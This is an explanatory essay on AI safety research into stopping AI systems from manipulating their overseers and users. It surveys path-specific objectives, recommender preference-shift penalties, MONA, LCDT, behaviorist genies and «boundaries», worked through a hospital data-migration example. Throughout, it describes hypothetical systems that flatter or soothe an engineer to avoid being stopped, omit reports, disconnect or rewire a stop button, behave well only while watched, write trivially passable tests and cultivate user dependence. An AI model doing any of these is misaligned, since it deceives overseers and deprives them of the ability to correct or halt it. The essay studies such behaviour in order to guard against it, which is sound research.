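flattering report: 10 + 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 11.5

and flatters her. A designer could neutralise the archive as well, and then the next thing she controls, but all these routes pass through what the engineer thinks. It would be simpler to remove the incentive there.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a general way to do this with path-specific objectives, the family to which causal indifference belongs. In the hospital, such an objective would leave every causal route through the engineer's opinion out of the system's calculations. The system would score each report as if she held the opinion that a default report would have given her. If the default is the plain report, she grants access with probability 0.3 in both calculations:

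plain report: 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 10.6

flattering report: 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 10.5

The system now sends the plain report. Flattery would still work on her, but the system gets no credit for it.

### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Their main example is a person's beliefs or preferences. People may disagree about which political views are better, or think it wrong for a machine to favour any of them. Designers may not trust their own description of a good opinion. Some states are delicate for other reasons. Deliberately moving a share price may be illegal, for example, and a system that could rewrite its own reward mechanism could escape any penalty for doing so.

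Designers may also leave a state out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law and ignore the political consequences. This reason fits an overseer best. Even if the hospital knew what the engineer ought to conclude, it would want her to reach that conclusion independently, because her judgement is a check on the system.

Removing the incentive makes a delicate state safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They also borrow a distinction from computer security, where making users type "delete" before a website erases their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. A path-specific objective is meant for states that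 are protected against accidents but not against deliberate interference. It removes the incentive to interfere and relies on the state's stability to prevent accidental harm.

### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

The method divides the world at each step into a robust part, *S*, and a delicate part, *Z*. In the ordinary causal diagram, the system's actions affect both parts, the two parts affect each other, and both affect the reward. The path-specific diagram drops the arrows into *Z* from the system's actions and from *S*. The score of an action *a* is then

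score(*a*) = E[*U* with action *a*, later policy π, and *Z* = *Z*(*ā*)].

Here *U* is the total reward, π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards, and *ā* is a default action. *Z*(*ā*) is the course the delicate state would have taken after the default action. No path leads from the system's action to *Z* any more, so by the path rule the system has no incentive to influence it.

The arrows out of *Z* remain. The system still takes account of the engineer's opinion when it predicts whether she will open the archive, but it treats that opinion as something it can't change. If something else changes her mind, the system adapts rather than trying to keep her opinion constant.

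Someone has to estimate the "natural" course of the delicate state, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of doing so:

| Method | What it puts in place of the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | the course it would take under a trusted default policy | the designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | the course given by a rule for how the state usually moves | the designers know how it tends to change |
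| Fixed state | its present value | they can record that value and expect little change |

The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. If the hospital estimated the engineer's natural opinion from a survey she filled in after reading the report, the system could raise its score by changing her answers, so the incentive would return.

The score is also hard to measure, because no experiment can identify it beyond a single step without further assumptions. A direct test would need an engineer to experience all the practical results of one report while her opinion developed as though she had read another. Designers can calculate the score in a simulation, but its accuracy then depends on the simulation.

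The choice of default also matters, because the system plans as if the person were in the default state. Suppose it can save an intermediate copy of the records, which lowers its score by 0.5 points but rescues 2 points' worth of work if the engineer stops the migration. She presses the button with probability 0.4 after a plain report, so the copy's expected benefit is 0.8 points and the system should make it. If the default is to send no report, she would press with probability only 0.1 in the default state, so the system calculates a benefit of 0.2 points and doesn't make the copy. It makes this choice even if the hospital requires it to send her a plain report every Friday.

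### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is trying to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The short path is fast, but a person is standing on it, and beyond the path there is a river. The agent has three actions:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, end | reward 1, end |
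| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, end |
| Barge | the person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and collects 10. A path-specific agent with a fixed state evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path. It scores barging and taking the short path at 0 and taking the long path at 1, so it takes the long path.

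In this small world, a designer could subtract 11 points for barging. The ordinary agent's plan would then be worth 10 − 11 = −1, while the long path is worth 1. The path-specific agent behaves well without the penalty, so the method could be useful where nobody knows how to write such a penalty.

In another version, the agent takes a random action one time in ten and sometimes barges by accident. It then takes the short path, since the person is already in the river. By the penalised measure it averages 0.9, slightly below the perfect score of 1. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, and it often is, but the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river. Similarly, a system that had misled its overseer by accident would have no reason to correct her mistake, and could take advantage of it.

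### Who has to hold the model

The agent in the barging example represents the person only as a position. For the engineer, the calculation needs a state variable for her opinion, a forecast of how that opinion would have changed under the default, and an estimate of how often someone with that opinion grants access. This doesn't require a psychological model, but a signal variable such as "access granted" would not be enough, because it would not separate the effect of her opinion from the report's other effects.

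The system itself doesn't need to contain any of this. The designers can calculate the scores during training and give the system only the results, and it may then learn to send plain reports without a variable for anyone's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the designers can even use facts about the delicate state that the system can't observe. But the designers have to find out what people believe or prefer, which is hard, and make a moral choice about which parts of a person count as delicate.

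### A news recommender that changes its readers

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a small simulation of a news site to study this kind of incentive. The site's recommender predicts what users will click, and its accuracy can improve either because it learns what users like or because the users become easier to predict.

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step it draws a user, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Two things then change:

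- *Interests.* Users of that type become a little more interested in the type of article at the top, whatever it was, and correspondingly less interested in the rest. This imitates the finding that people are more likely to believe a story they have already seen.
- *Loyalty.* Users of that type come back more or less often, depending on how much the top article interested them.

Krueger and colleagues ran twenty recommenders side by side, each with its own copy of the user population. Each recommender is a small neural network that updates after a click to better predict similar clicks. This learning rule does not reward it for making later users more predictable. Changing users would raise accuracy, so the network has an incentive to change them, but it does not act on it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden.

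The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning neural networks. Every ten steps, copies of the most accurate fifth of the recommenders replaced the least accurate fifth. By then, a recommender's accuracy depended partly on how it had changed its users, so networks that had made their users more predictable were more likely to survive. This brought out the hidden incentive, even though the researchers hadn't changed the measure of success and no network had to plan.

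Accuracy rose faster with population-based training than with ordinary training. The users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of user left. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, it caused less, so a designer who tested only weak recommenders could have concluded that the method was harmless.

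Krueger and colleagues had hoped to prevent this by moving each recommender to a different copy of the users at every step, so that it wouldn't benefit from its own effects on them. This had worked in simpler tests but failed here, probably because the copies diverged and what suited one no longer suited another.

### Less drift, but still some

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the same simulation. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust because they assumed that a site shouldn't try to change what people like but may earn their loyalty with good service. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders get copied. The new score measured how well each recommender would have done if the users' interests had stayed as they were at the start (fixed state), had followed a simple rule (state baseline), or had developed under a recommender that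 chose articles at random (policy baseline). The designers' scoring program contained the table of interests, while the networks received only each user's type and clicks.

All three versions reduced the drift in interests over 2,000 steps, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy hardly suffered, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. Moving recommenders between copies of the users slowed the drift at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift.

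However, users' interests still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing each type of user the same topic. The simulated users' interests are unstable, so a recommender can still change them substantially without an incentive to do so.

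How much this matters for real people depends on how stable their opinions are. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, because most people can think critically when they meet influences from many directions. An overseer's beliefs are less likely to be stable. The engineer learns most of what she knows about the migration from the system's own reports, so she meets few other influences. Designers can show that a state is unstable by finding one harmless-looking action that damages it, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a state is stable.

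### The sword and the mace

Carey and colleagues had proposed a simpler version of the method, which scores a social media system on the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of on actual clicks. The predictions must exclude the effects of changed opinions, for example by being learned from users who each saw only one post. They also warned that removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it. This objection applies to the general method too.

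Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman showed in 2021 how a proxy could make the method fail. In their example, a mobile game sells weapons and chooses each new player's first opponent. The player loses to a stronger opponent and then buys a weapon. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, and new players know it. Say the longsword costs $5 and the mace $20. Players who lose to a mace come to think it is better and buy one. The game therefore has an incentive to change how players rank the weapons.

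To remove the incentive, the designers have the system predict each purchase as if the player still ranked the weapons equally, with everything else as it is after the fight. But the fight also taught the player something about how to use the opponent's weapon. The system must therefore predict what someone would buy who has learned to use a mace and still doesn't think it better than a longsword. No such player appears in its data, because everyone who fought a mace changed in both respects. Two explanations fit the data equally well:

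| Explanation of past purchases | Predicted sale after fighting a longsword | Predicted sale after fighting a mace |
|---|---|---|
| Players buy the weapon they think better, and the cheaper one if they see no difference | $5 | $5 |
| Players buy the weapon they have learned to use | $5 | $20 |

The method works if the system learns the first explanation. If it learns the second, it matches new players with mace-wielders as before, and they still overrate the mace. The method can fail because the two variables overlap. If the flashy weapon were another sword, both fights would teach the same skill, so skill couldn't explain the difference in purchases and the method would succeed.

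More data may not help much, because the few players who might lose to a mace without changing their ranking would be unusual. One might be an artist who buys the mace for its looks and never notices how powerful a weapon is. The system would then treat every player according to its predictions about the artist.

The researchers behind the original design accepted that the system can still influence a variable that has no control incentive, especially when the variable is statistically related to the reward. In their view, the criterion was meant only to identify what a system would use as a means to its goal. They have since renamed the control incentive an *instrumental* control incentive to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger is greater because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Farquhar and colleagues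 class such cases as failures of stability. Their example is a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising, and they leave these "incentivized side-effects" to future work.

The reply is right if skill is what sells maces, because the system then uses skill as its means and the changed ranking is a side effect. But if the ranking sells the maces and the system wrongly attributes the sales to skill, its behaviour follows the incentive that the designers meant to remove. The causal diagram doesn't show this, because the error is in the learned predictions. Such errors are hard to catch because experiments can't identify path-specific scores.

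The difficulty is worse for an overseer than for a player, because the engineer's opinion of the migration consists largely of what she knows about it. Designers who want the system to keep her informed might treat her opinion as delicate and her knowledge as robust. The system can then attribute her decisions to her knowledge and choose which facts to tell her so that she makes the highest-scoring decision. If the designers treated her knowledge as delicate too, the system would leave out the Friday report to save computing time, as the indifferent systems did.

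### Penalising changes in preferences

Another approach is to keep the incentive but penalize the system for acting on it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalize a recommender when users' preferences depart from what the designers consider safe. One standard of safety is the user's initial preferences. The other is how preferences would change "naturally", ideally if users could see all the available content and choose freely among it. Nobody can observe this, so they approximate it with the preferences users would develop if the recommender showed content at random.

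The test for departure from these standards is how much a user would have valued the items they chose if they had held the safe preferences. A system that gets people to love something they would otherwise have hated scores well on engagement but badly on this test. The training objective is an equally weighted sum of engagement under users' current, initial and natural preferences.

They tested the idea on simulated users who are more predictable, and so more profitable, when they have certain preferences. With full access to how these users change, the results were:

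| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but only by changing users' tastes so that they chose things they would originally have found worthless. The penalty removed this effect and reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The rise in the sum is less informative, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that sum.

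This method needs a much fuller model of people than a path-specific objective with a fixed state does, because the designers have to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a neural network to do this on 7,500 records of ten interactions each, and assumed that they knew roughly how preferences lead to choices. The result comes close to a psychological model, though it leaves out most of what people believe. When they trained and assessed recommenders using only this network, it correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it was much less accurate about the unpenalised recommender, which most needed checking. It estimated the sum for that recommender at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, and the sum for the penalised one at 15.15, when the true figure was 15.52.

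Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties for manipulation applies here too, because the system still earns part of its score from engagement. A penalty on change also discourages good changes. Krueger and colleagues would rather a system have no incentive to change people's preferences than an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. If the hospital penalised departures from the engineer's initial opinion, the system would lower its score by reporting 400 missing records to her.

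Later work suggests that a better standard may be hard to find. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change and whom the system can influence. Each definition either allowed influence the person might not want or was too risk-averse.

### Shortening the system's horizon

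Changing someone's mind often benefits a system only later, so designers can also weaken the incentive to do it by limiting how far ahead the system's rewards extend. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to maximise, at each step, only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer may consider the distant future, but the estimate must not depend on what actually happened after the step. The paper proves that such a system has an incentive to control its present rewards but not any later state or reward. Those later states include a person's future opinions, so the proof covers them even if designers never define a variable for them.

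In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Under short-sighted training, it got no credit for making its next step easier, so it wrote useful tests. Its measured reward was lower than under ordinary training, but its code was better.

A migration system trained in this way would gain nothing by spending March winning the engineer's trust so that she would approve careless work in April. But if the approval comes from her, the system still has an incentive to influence her now, for example with a reassuring report that makes today's step look more useful than it is. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method can't prevent sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, within a single response.

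Short-sightedness is also easier to specify than to achieve. Krueger and colleagues tested it with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, so an agent that cares only about the present round should never cooperate. Simple learning methods nearly always passed this test. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with a large population, the agents often cooperated, although each learned only from its present reward. A company that trains short-sighted systems and keeps the ones its customers like best over a year could bring back the long-term incentive in the same way.

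Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calculates how short a horizon has to be. His model describes a system that only gives advice, and it represents the user by one number, ε, the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the system either gives its most helpful answer or sends a slightly less helpful message that makes the user more dependent. In the simplest case, such a message changes reliance from ε to

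ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is the strength of its effect. The message loses the system 0.1 points of approval now. Reliance raises approval in every later round, since a user who has stopped checking the answers rates them more highly.

In Oberman's example η is 0.01, each unit of reliance is worth one point per round, and a reward one round later counts for 95% as much. Starting from no reliance, a single such message in the first round of a 15-round session earns

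0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

which is less than the 0.1 it costs. In a 16-round session it has one more round in which to pay off and earns about 0.102. So if a reset returns reliance to zero after 15 rounds, the best policy is always to answer helpfully, while with 16 rounds the system starts to cultivate dependence. A cap on the user's reliance doesn't have this effect. As long as there is room below the cap for one more such message, the message pays as well as before. Oberman also shows that neither measure recovers what the user has already lost by following bad advice.

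The reset can work without the advice system having a model of the user, because the limit is part of how the system is deployed. But whoever sets the limit needs to know how quickly this user comes to rely on advice. If η were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the longest safe session would fall from 15 rounds to 6. The reset also has to reduce the user's reliance, and wiping the system's memory may not do that, because an engineer who remembers fifteen good answers may still trust the sixteenth.

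## Is it enough to know that a person is there, without knowing what they think?

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change the engineer's opinion, but somebody has to track that opinion and forecast how it would have developed by itself. It would be less work to mark her as a person in the system's model and leave out what she thinks. Such a mark can remove the system's reason to try to influence her, but it is not enough to tell whether a given report informs or misleads her.

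### Ignoring effects on other agents

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger propose a rule under which a system reasons as if its choices could not affect any other agent's decisions. Other agents include people, other AI systems and the system itself at any later time. LCDT stands for "Lonely CDT", where CDT is causal decision theory, the standard rule of choosing the action whose effects have the highest expected value.

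Take the engineer's Friday decision again, with a press probability of 0.4 after a plain report and 0.1 after a soothing one. Suppose the soothing report now takes extra computing time, so that a finished migration is worth 9.9 points after it instead of 10. An ordinary system would still soothe her. Two paths lead from the report to the score:

report → engineer's decision → score

report → computing time → score

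An LCDT system works through this diagram as follows:

1. It marks the nodes that are decisions by other agents, in this case the engineer's decision.
2. On every path from its own choice to a marked node, it cuts the last arrow. Here that is the arrow from the report to the engineer's decision.
3. It gives the marked node a fixed forecast, based on a prior estimate of its own behaviour. If it expects to send each report half the time, it expects a press with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, whichever report it is now considering.
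4. It picks the action with the highest expected score in the altered diagram.

The scores are now

plain report: 0.75 × 10 = 7.5

soothing report: 0.75 × 9.9 = 7.425

and the system sends the plain report. A different prior would change the 0.75 in both lines but not the choice.

The mark contains no information about the engineer's mind, but the system may still know a lot about it. The cut applies only when the system makes a choice. The rest of the time, the system can keep an accurate model of her, including the fact that soothing reports work. It also gains nothing by rewriting itself to drop the rule, because its own later decisions are behind a cut too.

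### Misbehaving where people can see it

Shimi and Hubinger are most concerned about deception in which a system behaves well in training but will misbehave once its overseers release it. In one of their test problems, a system passes through several stages without knowing which one it is in. At a training stage, an overseer is watching. Misbehaving there earns 1 point and ends the run, while behaving well earns nothing but lets the system move on. At a deployment stage, nobody is watching, and misbehaving earns 4 points. With one stage of each kind, a system that always misbehaves gets 1 point. A system that behaves well three times in eight averages about 1.56, because it sometimes gets through training and misbehaves afterwards.

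An LCDT system with bad goals always misbehaves in training, because good behaviour could benefit it only through the overseer, and it treats its actions as having no effect on the overseer. Shimi and Hubinger consider this a success, because designers can see the misbehaviour and correct it. In the discussion of the proposal, Hubinger says that LCDT is meant to produce a system that never deceives, not one with good goals. If the system behaves well in training, designers know that it isn't doing so to trick them.

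### What the cut doesn't cover

The cut removes the system's incentive to influence the engineer's decision, but not its incentive to change what that decision does. One reader imagined a system that swaps the wiring of two buttons, so that each does what the other used to do. This doesn't influence which button a person presses, so LCDT gives the system no reason to avoid it. Similarly, the migration system could disconnect the button. It expects a press with probability 0.25 whatever it does, so disconnecting the button raises its expected score from 7.5 to 10. Indifference methods would have removed that incentive.

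Shimi and Hubinger reply that the system would have no reason to hide the rewiring, since it ignores its effects on anyone who might notice, so designers should notice the fault during training. The reader partly agrees, but points out that the system would have no reason to reveal it either. If designers train away every trick they notice, only those they miss will remain.

An LCDT system also still has real influence on people as a side effect. It would accept any amount of damage to the engineer's judgement for a tiny gain elsewhere, so it would leave out the Friday report to save computing time, as the indifferent systems did. Hubinger accepts that such a system might do harmful things, and again relies on training to expose them. That works when the damage is visible, but an engineer who never got a report may not know that she has missed anything.

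The system can also exploit what people already believe. Another reader described a penalty taker who shoots better to the left, facing a goalkeeper who expects that. An LCDT player treats the goalkeeper's expectation as fixed and may therefore shoot right. The authors replied that this is hardly deception, because the shot openly reveals what the player wants. An overseer might still object. An LCDT system has no incentive to make the engineer believe that silence means all is well, but if she already wrongly believes this, the system can plan around it.

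### Deciding what counts as an agent

All of this depends on which nodes are marked as decisions. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that if the system models a human as a mechanism in which no single part is an agent, LCDT allows it to deceive that human. One reader imagined such a system reasoning that it could never influence an agent but had found useful inputs to a biological neural network. In the hospital, the system might model the engineer as a chain running from the text on her screen, through her eye movements, to the pressure on a key. No node in that chain would be marked as a decision, so LCDT would leave the arrow from the report in place.

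Marking her decision correctly might not be enough either. Suppose the hospital also scored the system on her stress, measured by a wristband. The path from the report to her pulse to the score contains no decision, so nothing cuts it, and the system again has an incentive to soothe her.

Shimi and Hubinger hope that "agent" is a natural enough concept for a system to learn by default, especially a language model, since so much human writing relies on it. They also suggest teaching the system to imitate how people attribute intentions. People tend to see agents where there are none, so the system would be more likely to cut too much than too little. A reader added that an imperfect set of marks would still suppress some manipulation. That is true, but an effective system might find its best opportunities for manipulation where marks are missing.

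By November 2021, Hubinger considered this the main weakness. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger presents LCDT as a proof of concept and predicts that the final solution won't look much like it, because specifying what an agent is adds a lot of complexity.

### Planning with a later self

Cutting the arrows to the system's own later decisions makes it hard to carry out a plan in steps. Suppose the migration system can install a copying tool today, at a cost of 1 point, and use it tomorrow to finish a job worth 10. An ordinary planner expects that if it installs the tool, it will use it, so installing is worth 10 − 1 = 9. An LCDT system has a fixed forecast *q* of the probability that tomorrow's system will run the tool, and this doesn't depend on whether the tool is there. Installing is then worth

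10*q* − 1.

If *q* is 0.05, the result is −0.5 and the system never starts. If *q* is 0.9, the result is 8 and it installs the tool.

So although the prior made no difference to the choice of report, it now determines whether the system can plan at all. A designer could set the prior so that the system expects to do nothing after the present step. This prevents long plans, but may also prevent the system from thinking a problem through. If the system instead expects to keep deciding as it does now, it can plan long-term again, at least where no other agent is involved. Shimi and Hubinger agree with this analysis and don't claim to know where the prior should come from.

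The altered diagram can also produce contradictory predictions. In an example by Joe Collman, a system is considering whether to burn someone's kite. It can predict that the kite will be gone, but it can't let that change its forecast of what the owner will do. It may therefore be 99% sure that the kite no longer exists and 80% sure that its owner is still flying it. Hubinger accepts the contradiction because it appears only when the system chooses and doesn't affect what the system learns. Collman worries that nonsensical predictions will lead to poor choices, which seems a justified concern for any job in which the system's actions change what people are able to do.

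An LCDT system couldn't even ask someone to open a door, because it would expect the person to act the same way whether or not it asked. The defence is that it could still be used for imitation. Shimi and Hubinger's main example is HCH, a hypothetical setup in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies, who can consult further copies. The system scores well if its answer matches the one HCH would give. It can improve the match by changing its own answer, without having to influence another agent, and it gains nothing by making HCH easier to predict.

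To predict what a person would say after long reflection, the system needs an excellent psychological model of them, which is far more than knowing that they are there. Collman argued that an accurate simulation of HCH would itself contain parts that count as agents. The system would then misjudge any adjustment to its own simulation, which Hubinger called a real concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hubinger also disagree about whether imitation makes the result any safer. Yudkowsky holds that if a system's plans achieve chosen, far-reaching effects, the system must have reasoned about those effects somewhere. Hubinger agrees that this reasoning happens, but says the system uses it only to work out what the imitated person would do. If that person would deceive the overseer, so will the imitation, and the only remedy Hubinger offers is to imitate someone who wouldn't.

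### A system that may not model minds

An LCDT system can know a great deal about people, because LCDT only restricts how it uses that knowledge. Yudkowsky has suggested restricting the knowledge itself. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI system that carries out limited tasks on request (a "genie") and that its designers have prevented from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. Such a system could still be extremely good with materials and machines.

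The restriction is supposed to help with several dangers besides manipulation of the programmers. One is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, whom the system could harm. Arbital gives a list of what designers might need:

- a class of human models that are clearly too simple to be sapient;
- a reliable way to tell every time the system is trying to model a human, including when it models something that humans partly affect;
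- a test for computations that are not persons, which has no loopholes but passes enough harmless computations for the system to function;
- a way to notice attempts to model distant civilisations, and to stop them;
- a way to make these restrictions last in a system that can examine and change itself.

Recognising a model of a human would be very hard in a hospital. The migration system has to predict when the servers will be busy so that it can schedule its copying, and they are busy on Monday mornings because doctors are writing up the weekend's admissions. It also has to predict how clerks misspell names so that it can merge duplicate records. Forbidding every such prediction as modelling would stop the work, but allowing them all would let the system learn that migrations tend to halt after reports containing the word "missing", which is a forecast of the engineer's behaviour even though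 it doesn't mention her.

Designers could instead put these simple forecasts in the approved class. But a behaviorist genie with a simple forecast of how often she presses after each kind of report would still have an incentive to soothe her. It would be worse at inventing new ways to do so, because it couldn't work out why the old ones succeed. According to Arbital, such a genie would probably still require solutions to most of the problems of corrigibility.

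The article also considers letting the system have a more sophisticated model of some of the programmers' intentions, as long as the model wasn't good enough for psychological manipulation. A system that takes requests needs to know what people mean by them. However, knowing what people want overlaps with knowing how to manipulate them. If the system knows that the engineer wants complete records, it knows what to aim for, but it also knows which losses would make her stop the work and are therefore worth putting in an appendix. It might not know that she reads only the first page, but it could learn that, or something equivalent, from how often she stops the work after reports with different layouts.

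For a system that doesn't improve itself, human monitors could approve each new subject before the system models it, and never approve "strategies for manipulating programmers". Arbital warns that this would require constant vigilance, especially if the system tried to set up a new human-modelling domain every second. The monitors would also have to recognise a forbidden subject under an unfamiliar description, such as the forecast about the word "missing".

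An anonymous commenter on the article doubts that the idea is worth much attention yet. The commenter would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also doesn't see how designers could have roughly solved AI control and still have trouble whenever a system starts thinking about people, because that would point to something deeply wrong, which would probably cause harm in another way. The second argument works well against relying on ignorance to hold back a system that stands to gain from manipulation. It is weaker if the designers have removed the incentive as far as they can and want some protection against their own mistakes.

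### People as boundaries

A third approach represents a person by the line between them and everything else, and separates permitted from forbidden routes across it. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world at each moment into four parts:

- *V*, the viscera, or inside of a living thing;
- *P*, the passive boundary, which the outside mostly controls, such as the senses;
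- *A*, the active boundary, which the inside mostly controls, such as movements and speech;
- *E*, the environment.

If the boundary is intact, influence passes inwards from *E* through *P* to *V*, and outwards from *V* through *A* to *E*. A set of variables that separates two others in this way is called a Markov blanket. Critch measures leaks with conditional mutual information, which is the amount that one thing reveals about another to someone who already knows a third. Using a prime for the next moment, the inward leak, or infiltration, is

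I(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*).

Infiltration is zero if a complete description of the person, including everything they are sensing, predicts what they will think and do next as well as that description combined with information about the environment. A drug in the engineer's coffee would produce infiltration because it changes her thinking other than through her senses.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Chris Lakin, 2023) defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. Much of this definition's appeal is that nobody has to know what the human wants. Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* gives the example of a bacterium, which one can respect by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing its preferences.

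### Honest and dishonest messages through the same eyes

The engineer reads all three reports from the hospital on her screen and has no other access to the database. If you already knew her state of mind and every word on the screen, finding out whether 400 records were really missing wouldn't help you predict her next thought. Infiltration is therefore zero whether a report is honest or a lie. A report's truth depends on whether what she perceives matches the facts outside, and the formula leaves out that relation because it takes her perceptions as given.

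A comment under Lakin's article makes the same complaint in computer security terms, arguing that it is little comfort to know an attacker can hijack you only through the expected entry points.

Critch also considers more than the route an influence takes. In one example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex hasn't violated Bailey's boundary if Bailey's own decision rule kept operating and led Bailey to open up. So the test is whether an influence respects the other party's way of deciding. But a decision rule in this account only describes what someone will do, and they don't have to decide well. If the engineer always trusts the first page, her decision rule still operates when that page misleads her, so a misleading page can pass the test.

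David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, proposes a different test in the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*. The test starts from an ordinary model of how people respond to what they perceive. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse than a fuller model, in which influence can cross the boundary by any route. If the engineer reads a soothing report and is soothed as usual, the ordinary model has predicted her response correctly, so the system has not pierced the boundary. If her screen flickered in a pattern that put her in a trance, the ordinary model would fail to predict her response, and the system would have pierced the boundary.

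A reader had asked about a series of cases, and davidad's verdicts show where the test draws the line:

| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Speaking, and so distracting someone | probably not |
| Encasing a person's house in concrete with the person inside | probably |
| Keeping a cure from someone who is dying | definitely not |
| Offering a bad trade that someone will accept because of an advert they have just seen | definitely not |
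| Showing them the advert | maybe |

The verdict on the cure would also apply to the missing Friday report, since davidad doesn't count omitting something beneficial as piercing. Under the verdict on the trade, a system could exploit the engineer's existing mistakes. An advert would count as piercing only if it were an unprecedented stimulus. davidad calls this a weak point because familiar advertising is bad enough. In effect, the test detects unfamiliar influence, so it could miss an ordinary lie and might flag an honest explanation that was far clearer than anything the engineer had read before.

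A similar problem arises with cells. A reader observed that viruses often enter a cell without breaking through its membrane, because the cell lets them in as it does nutrients. The reader couldn't say what distinguishes viruses from nutrients without referring to the cell's preferences, which the boundary was supposed to make unnecessary.

davidad concludes that boundaries need additional criteria to address psychological harm, and mentions two. The first forbids superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Weaker AI systems in a sandbox would inspect each proposed action and reject any that they could read as a meaningful message. This would prevent the lie, but it would also end the honest reports, so the engineer would have to get her information elsewhere. The second is a criterion for deception that treats human mental states as beliefs about the world, which brings back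 at least part of a psychological model. Because a boundary alone doesn't separate testimony from manipulation, somebody has to either compare what the person comes to believe with the facts or close the channel.

### Finding the boundary, and agreeing to open it

Lakin suggests that a system could locate people's boundaries by causal discovery, working out from data what affects what. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports the objection that a Markov blanket can't easily follow something that moves. If the variables are small regions of space and time, a grasshopper's boundary runs through different variables after every jump. Demski later stopped endorsing the criticism. One reply to it was that statistical independence can define a blanket without tying it to fixed places.

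It is harder to decide how much the boundary should enclose. A reader of Lakin's proposal argued that no reasonably precise definition can both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. If the boundary is tight, there will be easy ways to harm someone without crossing it. If it includes everything that affects them, people will cross each other's boundaries all the time, and the test becomes whether the person affected has consented. For now, davidad accepts that boundaries cover only part of safety. He would add a few positive requirements, such as clean water, and he sees boundaries as one element of a larger safety plan, which is excerpted in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023).

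Protecting people's boundaries is harder because people can consent to having them crossed. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, davidad mentions a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation. Critch hopes to describe protocols by which people can open their boundaries, but davidad doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics. For an overseer, the protocol would also have to exclude consent that the system had obtained by manipulation.

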